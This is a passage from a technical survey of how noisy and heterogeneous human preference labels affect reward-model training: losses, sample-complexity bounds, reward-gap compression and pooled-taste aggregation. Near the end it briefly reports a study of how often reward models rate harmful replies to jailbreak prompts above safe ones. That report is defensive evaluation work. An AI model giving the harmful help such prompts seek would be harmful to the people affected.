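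A developer could apply the same procedure to reward models wherever a set of pairs has both gold labels and ordinary annotations. The developer would train one reward model on each set of labels and find the held-out pairs on which the two models rank the answers differently. Weighting each of those pairs by |2η − 1| would give an estimate of the noise floor. Some of the differences would be due to chance, so the developer would also need to compare two models trained on separate halves of the gold labels.

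Jha's comparison of experts and crowd workers in MultiPref comes close to such a test, but the experts' labels are not gold-standard, and two votes per group are too few to rule out chance.

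## Do the guarantees hold for the losses and networks used in practice?

The optimality results for ERM assume that the learner finds the model with the fewest training errors, in a class that contains the correct model. In practice, developers train reward models by minimising a smooth loss with gradient descent. Their networks may be too rigid to match the majority preference on every comparison, or so flexible that they also fit the annotators' mistakes.

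### A smooth loss in place of counted errors

On a single pair whose score can have any value, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the score equals the log-odds that a recorded label favours the first answer, ln(η̃/(1 − η̃)). This is positive exactly when most labels favour the first answer. A loss is *classification-calibrated* if the score that minimises it always has the right sign in this way. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) proves that when labels are flipped at a constant rate below one half, every calibrated loss leads to the same classifier as gold labels would, provided that the model can give any score to any example. The same reasoning covers instance-only noise.

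Calibration describes models that minimize the loss exactly, and the guarantee is weaker for models that only come close. If a model's average logistic loss is within δ of the lowest possible value, its noisy excess risk is at most √(2δ). A gap of 0.005, too small to notice on a training curve, still allows a noisy excess risk of 10%.

The bigger problem is the condition about free scores. In 2010, Long and Servedio proved that flipping labels at a constant rate can ruin a linear model trained with the logistic loss, or any of a broad family of convex losses, even when a perfect linear model exists. Van Rooyen and colleagues restate Long and Servedio's example, which fits reward models well. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of two features, accuracy and warmth, and the better answer in each pair is listed first.

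| Share of pairs | Better answer's lead in accuracy | Better answer's lead in warmth | Learned score with 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50 | 0 | 2.45 |
| 25% | 1 | 5 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 1 | −1 | −0.14 |

A model that uses only accuracy ranks every pair correctly, and training with the logistic loss on gold labels also produces a perfect model. If 10% of the labels are flipped at random, the ideal score for every pair becomes ln 9, or 2.2. An accuracy weight of 0.044 gives the pairs in the top row this score, and a much larger weight would greatly increase the loss from their flipped labels. But the same weight gives the other pairs a score of only 0.04. Training can reduce the loss by giving weight to warmth, which raises scores in the middle row five times as much as it lowers them in the bottom row. The loss is lowest at weights of about 0.049 for accuracy and 0.185 for warmth. These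 weights put the worse answer ahead in the bottom row, so the model is wrong on half of all pairs, however much data it has.

ERM with the 0-1 loss would pick a perfect model from the same labels, because flipping labels at a constant rate doesn't change which model makes the fewest errors. With the logistic loss, the model class has to contain the log-odds of the noisy labels, not just a classifier with the right signs.

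van Rooyen and colleagues note that the problem disappears in this example if the model can add a constant to every score. A reward model cannot do this, because a constant added to both rewards cancels out in r₁ − r₂.

Even a network with unlimited capacity is restricted, because its score for a pair must be the difference between two rewards. Suppose that answers to a prompt are excellent, good, fair or poor, that the gold label always favours the higher grade, and that annotators flip 10% of labels at random. Nearly all comparisons are between excellent and good, excellent and poor, or fair and poor, in equal numbers. For each of these pairs, the log-odds that the label favours the better answer are 2.2, so the network places both good and poor answers 2.2 below excellent ones, and fair answers 2.2 above poor ones. Fair answers therefore score the same as excellent ones and 2.2 higher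 than good ones. Direct comparisons of good and fair answers correct this order only if they make up more than about 5% of the data, whereas with gold labels even a few would be enough.

Nishimori and colleagues state that minimising any calibrated loss gives rewards that rank all answers correctly, as long as the majority is right on every pair. Their proof minimises the loss on each pair separately, but a single set of rewards can't always minimise it on every pair at once, as the four grades show. The result does hold for the logistic loss when the recorded labels themselves follow the Bradley-Terry model. Random flips break that model because they cap an answer's share of the votes at 90%, however large the gap in reward.

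### Losses that constant flips cannot mislead

A loss ℓ is *symmetric* if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals the same constant K for every score z. With a constant flip rate ρ, the average loss on a pair becomes

(1 − ρ)ℓ(z) + ρℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ρ)ℓ(z) + ρK.

With symmetric losses, such as the 0-1 loss, the label flips shrink all differences in expected loss between models by the same factor, so the best model in any class stays the best.

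van Rooyen and colleagues prove that the only convex losses with this property are straight lines, such as the *unhinged* loss, 1 − z. If the size of the weights is limited, its minimum has a simple form: the weights are proportional to the average of each recorded label times the features of its example. In the example with accuracy and warmth, the weights are in a ratio of 13.25 to 0.75 with or without flips, and the model ranks all pairs correctly.

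They also show that a strong penalty on squared weights makes other smooth convex losses behave the same way. The penalty keeps scores close to zero, where any smooth curve is nearly a straight line. Ordinary weight decay can therefore protect a linear reward model from this failure if strong enough.

In a test on Long and Servedio's example with 800 labels, a classifier trained with the hinge loss, a standard convex loss, had an average error rate of 15% at a flip rate of 10% and 42% at a flip rate of 40%. Training with the unhinged loss gave no errors at either flip rate. On one ordinary dataset, though, the unhinged loss gave an error rate of 19% without any noise, compared with 5% for the hinge loss, and it did better than the hinge loss only once 20% of the labels were wrong.

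A loss that is robust to label noise can still produce the wrong ranking. With the unhinged loss, an answer's reward is essentially the number of comparisons it wins minus the number it loses. In the example with four grades, good answers mostly lose to excellent ones and fair answers mostly beat poor ones, so the unhinged loss ranks fair above good even with gold labels.

Nishimori and colleagues recommend bounded symmetric losses, such as the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + eᶻ), and the ramp loss, which falls in a straight line between two flat stretches. The sigmoid loss would put the four grades in the right order, because it can reach its minimum on every comparison at once by spreading the rewards far apart. It also resists flipped labels, because its slope is small where a label contradicts a large reward gap. At a gap of 4, the slope has a magnitude of 0.02, compared with 0.98 for the logistic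 loss, so the flipped label has much less effect on the gap.

The researchers tested the losses on pairs of handwritten digits. They generated the labels from a Bradley-Terry model in which the digits set the rewards, then flipped some labels at random. The table shows how often a network trained on 10,000 pairs gave the larger digit the higher reward.

| Loss | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
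|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 89.8% | 80.8% | 73.9% | 66.2% | 58.3% |
| Unhinged | 77.7% | 76.9% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 61.6% |
| Sigmoid | 91.2% | 88.9% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 68.8% |
| Ramp | 92.2% | 89.9% | 86.8% | 82.2% | 70.8% |

Accuracy falls far less with the sigmoid and ramp losses than with the logistic loss. The differences are smaller in language models. When the same group trained a model directly on preferences from a public dataset, the sigmoid loss gave a win rate 3.0 points higher than the logistic loss when no preferences were deliberately flipped, and 5.2 points higher when 40% were.

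But a small slope also makes training ignore labels that would correct the model's early mistakes. In *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe symmetric losses as hard to optimise for image classifiers and look for a compromise. They treat the loss as a function of the probability u that the model gives to the recorded label, and divide the loss's steepest slope by its shallowest. This ratio is 1 for a straight line and infinite for the Bradley-Terry loss, −log u, because that loss becomes arbitrarily steep as u approaches zero.

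For two possible labels, their theorem implies that if the ratio is at most (1 − ρ)/ρ, the best prediction on a pair is the same as under gold labels, which is full confidence in the better answer. At a flip rate ρ of 30%, the ratio can be as high as 2.3. The loss −log(u + a) has a ratio of (1 + a)/a, so a = 0.75 is enough. Choosing a therefore requires a rough idea of the highest flip rate.

Nishimori and colleagues assume in their guarantee that the flip rate is the same for every pair, and they leave varying noise to future work. With instance-only noise, a symmetric loss weights each pair by 1 − 2ρ(x), where ρ(x) is the flip rate. This weighting does no harm if the model can get every pair right. If directional noise reverses the majority, changing the loss does not help, because every loss in this family then favours the worse answer.

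### Models that cannot get every pair right

When no available model ranks every pair correctly, uneven noise can make ERM choose a worse model, as the example of easy and hard pairs showed. A mistake on a pair adds |2η̃ − 1| to the noisy risk, so ERM favors models whose mistakes fall on contested pairs, where η̃ is near 1/2.

Suppose gold labels are certain and there are two types of pair. Type A makes up 40% of the data and has a flip rate of 5%, while type B makes up 60% and has a flip rate of 30%. The model is too simple to get both types right. A mistake on a type A pair adds 0.9 to the noisy risk, and a mistake on a type B pair adds 0.4, which gives the following totals.

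| Model | Added noisy risk | Error on noisy labels | Error on gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on A, wrong on B | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 44% | 60% |
| Right on B, wrong on A | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 56% | 40% |

ERM chooses the model in the top row and errs on 60% of pairs, although 40% was possible. No amount of data changes this. The majority is right on every pair, so the extra 20 points come entirely from uneven noise and a limited model together. With a flip rate of 5% on A, ERM chooses the worse model whenever the flip rate on B exceeds 20%.

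When gold labels are certain and there is enough data, ERM's gold error is at most the lowest gold error in the class times the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. Here the ratio is 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. If all pairs are equally noisy, the ratio is 1 and ERM finds the best model in the class. A developer who knew the flip rates could get the same result with unequal noise by dividing each pair's weight by 1 − 2ρ(x), so knowing the flip rates can help even where there is no noise floor.

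In the comparison of AI-written research reports, experts agreed less on the arts (a kappa of 0.35) than on law (0.50). If the choices were evenly balanced, the average margin was at most 0.59 on the arts and 0.71 on law. A reward model that had to neglect one of two equally common subjects would lose less accuracy on noisy test labels by neglecting the one with the smaller margin.

Some conflicts remain however large the network is, because rewards rank answers in a single order, while majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose A is truly better than B, and B than C. Annotators choose A over B 60% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, but they choose C over A 80% of the time because C is very long. Any ranking contradicts at least one of these majorities. ERM keeps the largest majority, C over A, and gives up one of the others. The model is then wrong on two of the three pairs, although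 the majority was wrong on only one.

The same restriction can correct mistakes. If annotators chose A over B and B over C 70% of the time each, and C over A only 55% of the time, ERM would override the false majority for C over A and rank all three answers correctly. A network that treats similar pairs alike can correct isolated errors for the same reason. A bias that affects a whole family of similar pairs is harder to correct, because few similar pairs have correct majorities to outweigh it.

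### Memorised labels

Large networks have the opposite problem, since they can fit every label in the training set, including the wrong ones. A network that has memorised its labels no longer follows the majority label among similar pairs. Suppose it gives each new pair the label of the most similar training pair. If gold labels are certain and 30% of training labels are flipped at random, it is wrong on about 30% of new pairs, however many labels it was trained on. With a majority vote among similar pairs, the error would shrink towards zero as the number of labels grew.

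The experiment with handwritten digits looks like a case of this. If the rewards equal the digits, a label drawn from the Bradley-Terry model favours the larger of two different digits about 91% of the time. Flipping 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the labels reduces this share to 83%, 75%, 67% and 58%. The network trained with the logistic loss scored 81%, 74%, 66% and 58% at these noise levels. It was right about as often as its individual training labels, even though most labels for every pair of different digits favour the larger one. The network made a hundred passes over the data, so it had ample opportunity to memorise the labels. The sigmoid and ramp losses may have done better largely because they pull the model only weakly towards labels that contradict it.

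The theory does not rule out memorisation, because its bounds barely constrain the error of such flexible models. The sampling term in ERM's upper bound is proportional to √(V/n), where V is the VC dimension and n is the number of labels. For a linear model with 4,096 features and 100,000 labelled comparisons, √(V/n) is about 0.2. For a network with billions of adjustable weights, V can far exceed n, and the bound then allows any error.

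### A simple classifier on frozen features

Zhu and colleagues accept that training a large network directly on noisy labels often fails, so they propose a two-step method. They first freeze a network trained without the noisy labels and use its internal representation of each image as features. They then fit a linear classifier to the uncorrected noisy labels.

They compared this with four methods designed for wrong labels, ProMix, ILL, PLS and DivideMix, on images labelled by people. CIFAR-10N, which they also used to estimate signal strength, has five sets of labels: one from the majority vote of three annotators, three from single annotators, and a "Worst" set that uses a wrong label wherever any of the three annotators made a mistake. CIFAR-100N has a hundred categories. They took the features from DINOv2, a large image model trained on unlabelled images.

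| Training labels | Linear classifier on DINOv2 | ProMix | ILL | PLS | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority of three | 98.7% | 97.7% | 96.4% | 96.1% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10N, single annotators | 98.7–98.8% | 97.4–97.6% | 96.0–96.1% | 95.9–96.1% | 95.2% |
| CIFAR-10N, "Worst" | 95.7% | 96.3% | 93.6% | 93.8% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-100N | 83.2% | 73.8% | 68.1% | 73.3% | 71.1% |

Ignoring the noise gave the best result everywhere except on the "Worst" labels, where ProMix led by 0.6 points. Replacing the ordinary loss with the sigmoid loss on the same frozen features raised accuracy on "Worst" to 96.7%, slightly above ProMix. On CIFAR-100N, the same change lowered accuracy from 83.2% to 82.0%.

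Much of the lead comes from DINOv2. With frozen features from an older network trained on labelled photographs, the linear classifier reached only 89.2% on the majority labels and 62.9% on CIFAR-100N, below all four rival methods. The fairer evidence for ignoring noise is the small loss of accuracy when the features stay the same. When Zhu and colleagues replaced half of all labels with random wrong ones, the classifier on DINOv2 features fell only from 99.3% to 99.1%. Noise that varied between images did more harm. Accuracy was still 98.2% with 30% wrong labels, but fell to 93.4% with 40% and 74.7% with 50%.

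They also ran a test without freezing the features. They started from a smaller version of DINOv2 with a fitted linear classifier, then trained the whole network on the same labels.

| Training labels | Frozen features | Whole network trained |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 96.1% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10N, majority of three | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-10N, one single-annotator set | 94.4% | 88.0% |
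| CIFAR-10N, "Worst" | 91.1% | 67.4% |

Training the whole network improves performance when labels are clean but reduces it when they are noisy, by 24 points on the "Worst" set, where only 60% of labels are right.

### How far a reward model resembles this

A reward model is a pretrained language model with a small scoring layer on top. If developers trained only that layer, they would be fitting a linear classifier to differences between frozen features, which is almost exactly what Zhu and colleagues did.

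Developers usually update the whole language model as well, which resembles the right-hand column of the last table. However, they often make only one pass over the comparisons to avoid overfitting, so the network has much less chance to memorise labels than the digit network did in a hundred passes. The image experiments therefore probably overstate the danger for a reward model trained with a single pass. A developer can test whether updating the whole network helps by training the small layer alone on the same comparisons, which takes little compute, and comparing the two models' accuracy on held-out pairs.

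The images were also unusually easy to classify. A linear classifier on DINOv2 features gets 99% of them right when trained on clean labels, so the class of linear classifiers nearly contains the right answer. Nobody has shown that a linear function of a language model's features closely matches the gold judgement on preferences. If none does, freezing the features avoids memorisation but makes the model more rigid, and the trade-off between types A and B returns.

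Frozen features also don't protect against directional noise. A language model's features probably encode the length, formatting and tone of an answer, so even a linear layer can learn that annotators like long answers. A simple model helps when errors have no pattern, because it can't fit them, but it can fit a bias that annotators share, because that bias is a simple pattern.

### The rate at which ERM learns

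Even when the class contains the right answer and the learner counts errors, another method may still learn faster than ERM, depending on how common close votes are. Theorists usually assume one of two conditions. Under the *Massart condition*, the noisy posterior η̃ is at least a fixed distance γ from one half on every pair. The *Tsybakov condition*, which resembles the margin condition for clean posteriors, allows close votes as long as they are rare. It requires the share of pairs with η̃ within t of one half to be at most a constant times t^(θ/(1−θ)), where θ lies between 0 and 1.

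If annotators err more often when two responses are close in quality, as Sun and colleagues assume, the Massart condition fails, but the Tsybakov condition can hold. If margins are spread evenly, the Tsybakov exponent θ is one half.

Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning under Tsybakov Noise*, settled a question about this condition that had been open for twenty years. With d for the VC dimension and n for the number of labels, no method can guarantee an excess risk that falls faster than

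(d/n)^(1/(2−θ)).

Ignoring constants, with 1,000 labels per unit of VC dimension, this is about 3.2% as θ approaches 0, 1% at θ = ½, and 0.1% as θ approaches 1. The best known guarantee for ERM, which Massart and Nédélec proved in 2006, replaces d/n with (d/n)·log(n/d). At θ = ½, the logarithm raises this from 1% to 4.6%, and getting back to 1% takes about 14 times as many labels.

Hanneke and colleagues remove the logarithm with a different algorithm, which works in rounds:

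1. It runs ERM on part of the data and keeps every classifier whose error is close to the lowest.
2. Among these, it looks for two classifiers that disagree on many examples. Since both have nearly the same error, the labels on those examples must be nearly balanced. It sets the examples aside as a noisy region and repeats the search until no such pair of classifiers is left.
3. It applies the same procedure to the noisy region, which separates out still noisier parts. The number of rounds grows extremely slowly with the data, like the logarithm of a logarithm.
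4. It runs ERM in each region separately and returns a single classifier from the original class that does nearly as well as ERM in every region.

Separating the regions prevents chance variation on heavily contested examples from affecting choices elsewhere.

This does not prove that ERM is slower. The logarithm appears in an upper bound for ERM, and the matching lower bound applies to all methods, so a better proof might show that ERM achieves the faster rate. When there is no noise, the logarithm is unavoidable for some classes, both for ERM and for every other method that must return a classifier from the class, but ERM already achieves the best rate when there is no restriction on close votes.

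The new algorithm's practical advantage over ERM is doubtful. Unlike ERM, it needs the constants in the Tsybakov condition as inputs. At θ = ½, the proof of its guarantee also requires at least on the order of 12²⁴, or 8 × 10²⁵, labels per unit of VC dimension.

Neither rate measures the noise floor. In this theory, the target is the classifier that predicts the more likely recorded label, so the majority label is correct by definition. If annotators share a bias, a method with a faster rate converges to the biased answer sooner.

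### What an efficient algorithm can find

All of these guarantees for ERM assume that we can find the model with the fewest errors. Finding it is NP-hard in general for a *half-space*, a classifier that checks whether a weighted sum of features is positive, so no known method does it quickly on every dataset. A reward layer on frozen features is a half-space applied to the difference between two answers' features.

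Researchers have had polynomial-time algorithms for learning half-spaces with a constant flip rate since the 1990s. Learning them is much harder when the flip rate varies between examples. In 2019, Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos found the first polynomial-time algorithm with a useful guarantee for half-spaces under the Massart condition, whatever the distribution of the examples. Its error on noisy labels is at most slightly above the highest flip rate of any example.

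That guarantee can be far from the best possible. Suppose a half-space matches every gold label, and annotators flip 30% of the labels on 5% of pairs and none on the rest. The best half-space contradicts 1.5% of the recorded labels, but the algorithm is only guaranteed to contradict no more than about 30%. A classifier within that bound could still disagree with the gold labels on 31.5% of pairs, whereas ERM with unlimited labels would match them all.

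Diakonikolas, Kane, Manurangsi and Ren showed in 2022 that efficient algorithms cannot do much better in the worst case if learning with errors, a problem that much lattice cryptography relies on, takes nearly exponential time. In that case, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error below a constant fraction of the highest flip rate, even if the best half-space is almost perfect.

These hardness results rely on artificial distributions of examples, and features from a pretrained network may be much easier to work with. Hanneke and colleagues cite an earlier polynomial-time algorithm for half-spaces under Tsybakov noise, but they leave open whether any efficient algorithm can reach their optimal rate. Developers avoid the hard search when training a reward layer by using the logistic loss, which is convex and easy to minimise on frozen features. This brings back the risk Long and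 Servedio identified, unless the features are rich enough or the weight penalty is strong enough.

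## Does a correct ranking also give correct reward values?

The guarantees for ERM cover only which of two answers scores higher, but reinforcement learning also uses the difference between the two scores. Noisy labels can distort this difference even when the reward model ranks the pair correctly.

### How flips compress reward gaps

Suppose gold labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with a true reward gap Δ, and annotators flip each label with probability ρ. The first answer then wins a share

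ρ + (1 − 2ρ)σ(Δ)

of the recorded comparisons. A reward model that can fit this pair freely sets its gap to the log-odds of that share.

| True gap | Fitted gap, 5% flipped | Fitted gap, 20% flipped | Fitted gap, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 2.28 | 1.22 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 2.90 | 1.38 | 0.40 |

Flips multiply small reward gaps by about 1 − 2ρ and shrink large gaps proportionally more. They cap an answer's share of the votes at 1 − ρ, so the fitted gap never exceeds ln((1 − ρ)/ρ). At a flip rate of 20%, that limit is 1.39, and true gaps of 3 and 6 give almost the same fitted gap. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2024), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, prove that the fitted gap is at most 1 − ρ times the true one. The slope at zero of the curve relating the fitted gap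 to the true gap gives the tighter factor 1 − 2ρ.

With a penalty for drift, the size of these gaps affects how often the policy chooses each answer. If the penalty has weight β, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward. Suppose two answers are equally likely at the start, with a true reward gap of 3 and β = 1. With gold labels, the trained policy chooses the better answer 95% of the time. This falls to 91% with 5% of labels flipped and 77% with 20% flipped.

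A developer could lower β to make up for the smaller gaps, but no single β suits prompts with different flip rates. Lowering it to about 0.41 restores the 95% on the prompt with 20% flips, but on the prompt with 5% flips, the policy would then choose the better answer 99.6% of the time and lose nearly all its variety.

Unequal compression can also cause training to penalize a change that improves answers on average. Suppose a more cautious style improves the answer to one prompt by 2 points and worsens the answer to another, equally common prompt by 1.5. If annotators flip 20% of labels on the first prompt and 5% on the second, the reward model assigns a gain of 0.99 and a loss of 1.30. It ranks both pairs correctly, but the more cautious style lowers the average reward it assigns even though the true average rises.

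### Gaps that no longer add up

True reward gaps add up, so if A is 1.5 points better than B and B is 1.5 points better than C, A is 3 points better than C. With 20% of labels flipped, the log-odds of the recorded labels are 0.80 for A over B, 0.80 for B over C and 1.22 for A over C. The first two add up to about 1.6 rather than 1.22, so no assignment of rewards fits all three.

If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the gaps between neighbours are about 0.68 and the gap between A and C is about 1.37. The misfit would be hard to see in the training curve because it adds only about 0.002 to an average loss of 0.59, almost all of which comes from the randomness of the labels.

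Flipping labels at a constant rate doesn't change the ranking in this example, or in any other where annotators compare all pairs equally often. At the lowest loss, the model predicts as many wins for each answer as annotators recorded, so with equal comparisons, an answer that wins a larger share gets a higher reward. Constant flips move every share toward one half by the same factor, so the shares stay in the same order. In the earlier example of excellent, good, fair and poor answers, the ranking was wrong because annotators compared some pairs often and others almost never.

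### How fast the estimates improve

In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) consider d items, each with its own quality score. When the Bradley-Terry model is correct, they prove upper and lower bounds, matching up to constants, on the error in the estimated scores. The error depends on which pairs annotators compare. If only a long chain of comparisons links items A and Z, the errors along the chain accumulate. If no chain links them, the labels don't determine the gap between their scores. Comparisons within prompts therefore don't fix the level of one prompt's rewards relative to another's, unless the network shares information across prompts.

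Linking A and Z through other answers works only because the Bradley-Terry model relates win rates to distances. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) examines models without such a formula, including one in which the better item wins every comparison with the same probability. This is what happens when the gold labels are certain and each is flipped with the same probability. Suppose B and C each beat A in 80% of comparisons, and nobody has compared B with C. Under this model, no number of labels on the same pairs can show whether B or C is better. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the equal win rates would mean that B and C are equally good.

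A reward layer on frozen features fits the analysis of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They make three main assumptions:

1. The true reward is a weighted sum of d known features.
2. The weights and features are bounded, so no reward gap exceeds some limit G.
3. Every recorded label follows the Bradley-Terry model with the true reward.

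With n comparisons, the root-mean-square error of the fitted gaps on the training pairs is then, with high probability, at most on the order of

(1/γ)√(d/n),

where γ is the slope of the logistic function at the largest gap, σ(G)(1 − σ(G)). No method can improve on the dependence on d and n.

The factor 1/γ appears because lopsided comparisons carry little information about the size of a gap. Annotators choose the better answer 95% of the time at a gap of 3 and 99.8% at a gap of 6, so it takes many labels to tell the two gaps apart. Raising G from 1 to 3 multiplies the number of labels needed for the same guarantee by 19. For the earlier example, with 4,096 features and 100,000 comparisons, the bound at G = 3 is 4.5 times an unspecified constant, which may exceed the largest possible gap. The usual large-sample approximation is more encouraging, giving an error of about 0.45 if most comparisons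 are close calls.

Accurate reward gaps on the training pairs do not guarantee a good policy. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao construct a problem with four possible answers where choosing the answer with the highest fitted reward gives a true reward at least 0.1 below the best possible on average, for any number of comparisons n above one. This happens because an answer that the data hardly cover may get a high fitted reward by chance, and the policy then chooses it. On the same problem, the error of a pessimistic method, which subtracts a margin for uncertainty before choosing, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The researchers see the usual penalty for drift as a rough substitute for this margin.

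Chowdhury and colleagues extend the linear analysis to the case where annotators flip their own labels at random to keep their preferences private, and the learner knows the flip rate ρ. Using a loss that corrects for the flips, they obtain the same bound multiplied by 1/(1 − 2ρ). The same guarantee therefore takes 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many labels, as in classification. A common privacy setting requires flipping about 27% of labels, which multiplies the number needed by 4.7. They also prove that, when reward gaps are bounded, no private method can improve on their bound by more than a constant factor. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss has no such guarantee here, because it converges to the compressed gaps.

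### Neural networks and order consistency

The bounds for linear rewards are of little use for a network whose features change during training. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao gave a bound for nonlinear rewards, but it included a constant term that remained even with unlimited data. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) remove that term in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so their bound on the error in the network's weights goes to zero as the number of comparisons grows. They assume that the reward function is smooth, that some set of weights reproduces the true reward exactly, and that the data are informative about every direction in which the weights could move. The last condition fails when a network has more weights than comparisons, because n comparisons constrain at most n directions. A language model with billions of weights trained on 100,000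 comparisons therefore doesn't meet it.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, bound the error in the predicted preference probabilities instead of the weights. Their network takes a fixed embedding of each answer, with d coordinates, as input. In the simplest case, if the true preference probabilities have smoothness β, the bound on their measure of error falls roughly as n^(−β/(β + d)), where n is the number of comparisons. With β = 2 and d = 10, that is n^(−1/6), so halving the bound takes 64 times as many comparisons. With thousands of coordinates, the bound hardly falls as comparisons are added. The bound can explain success only if the reward depends on far fewer directions than the embedding has coordinates.

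Converting a preference probability p into a reward gap magnifies the error by a factor that grows with 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 when p is 50%, 21 at 95% and 101 at 99%. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing answers that are fairly close in reward. This has a drawback when labels are noisy, because annotators make more mistakes when answers are close.

*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also lets the reward take a general form and bounds the resulting loss in performance. The bound improves when few comparisons are close to evenly split. Developers can check this condition by estimating win probabilities, but they usually can't verify assumptions about the unknown true reward. However, the check relies on recorded preferences, and even a clear majority may be wrong.

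Sun and colleagues, who consider a correct order sufficient, call a reward model *order-consistent* if it ranks pairs as the annotators do. They prove that a model highly consistent with the annotators orders most pairs correctly, but the conditions are demanding. For example, if annotators are right at least 97% of the time on nearly every pair and the model agrees with 99.5% of their labels, the theorem guarantees that the model orders about 70% of pairs correctly. At typical rates of annotator agreement, even a perfect model would match far fewer than 99.5% of the labels.

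They also propose replacing the Bradley-Terry loss with an ordinary classifier that looks at one answer at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. A well-trained classifier learns each answer's average chance of winning, so it ranks answers by their share of wins. The Bradley-Terry fit also ranks answers this way when annotators compare all pairs equally often.

### Why these errors vanish and the noise floor does not

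The estimation errors go to zero because the theorems define the true reward as the one that generated the labels. Chance variation is then the only source of error, and more data averages it out. Im and Grigas instead compare the model with gold labels, which can differ from the recorded labels in unknown ways.

Both results can hold at once, for example when annotators are biased toward length. Suppose they act as if every extra 100 words were worth 0.3 points. Their labels then follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with a reward equal to the true reward plus this bonus. If length is among the features, the fitted reward converges to the biased one at the rate √(d/n), and every assumption about the labels that a developer could test holds. Suppose also that a short answer is truly better by 0.5 points than one with 200 more words. The gold label is the short answer with probability 0.62,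 but the fitted gap approaches −0.1, so the model ranks the longer answer higher and has an excess risk of 0.24 on this pair.

The same labels would arise if users really valued length at 0.3 points per 100 words, and the fitted reward would then be right. This is the two-world argument again. It doesn't apply to the estimation bounds, which assume that only the second world is possible, or to the result of Chowdhury and colleagues, which assumes that the learner knows the flip rate.

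### What a pooled fit converges to when tastes differ

Much of the disagreement between annotators may reflect taste rather than error. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat an annotator's identity as *hidden context*, information that affects the label but is never given to the reward model. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled labels ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an answer beats the others. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, a small penalty on large rewards, and a model that can assign any reward to any answer.

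The Borda count can differ from both the majority preference and the average benefit to users. Suppose 60% of users rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows the utility each group gets from each answer.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 60% of users | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for 40% of users | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average utility | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
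| Share of comparisons won | 60% | 70% | 20% |

Most users prefer A to either alternative, and A has the highest average utility. But B wins every comparison with C, so B has the largest share of wins, and the Bradley-Terry fit scores it about 0.3 points above A. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the majority agrees with average utility on every pair. ERM with the 0-1 loss would rank A first, because that ranking contradicts the fewest labels.

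The order of A and B also depends on whether C is in the data. Without C, A wins 60% of its comparisons and ranks first. Adding weak answers to a dataset can therefore change how the reward model ranks the good ones, even when annotators' preferences stay the same.

If the variation in taste has the same distribution for every answer and is independent across answers, then under mild conditions the pooled fit ranks answers by average utility. This assumption resembles the symmetric biases from which Sun and colleagues derived the Bradley-Terry model. The assumption fails when a minority cares far more about some answers than the majority does. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant whose users are mostly well-off. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. The pooled fit therefore favours answers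 that leave the grants out, even if the information matters a great deal to the few who need it.

Mixed instructions have the same effect as mixed tastes. In Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset, some annotators chose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one, and the reward model's input does not include the instruction. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested models on pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful reply higher in 3.7% of cases, one trained only on the helpfulness labels in 52.4%, and one trained on both in 25.1%. They also trained a model to predict a range of scores for each reply and judged replies by the low end of that range. This reduced the 25.1% rate to 13.4%, but accuracy on helpfulness fell by two percentage points, to 66.2%.

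### Pooled preferences that no reward can represent

Differing tastes, like flips, can produce preferences that don't fit any set of rewards. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) give a test for this in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. Rewards can reproduce the recorded shares only if, for every three answers, the log-odds of the first over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first sum to zero.

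Suppose that two thirds of annotators prefer the first answer to the second, two thirds the second to the third, and two thirds the third to the first. The log-odds sum to 3 ln 2, or 2.08. The best available reward gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. Dong and colleagues prove that the average loss over three such pairs must exceed the lowest conceivable loss by at least

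κS²/18,

where S is the sum of the log-odds and κ is the smallest value of p(1 − p) among the pairs. Here that is 0.053, close to the actual excess of 0.057. The proof covers rewards whose predictions are no more extreme than the recorded shares.

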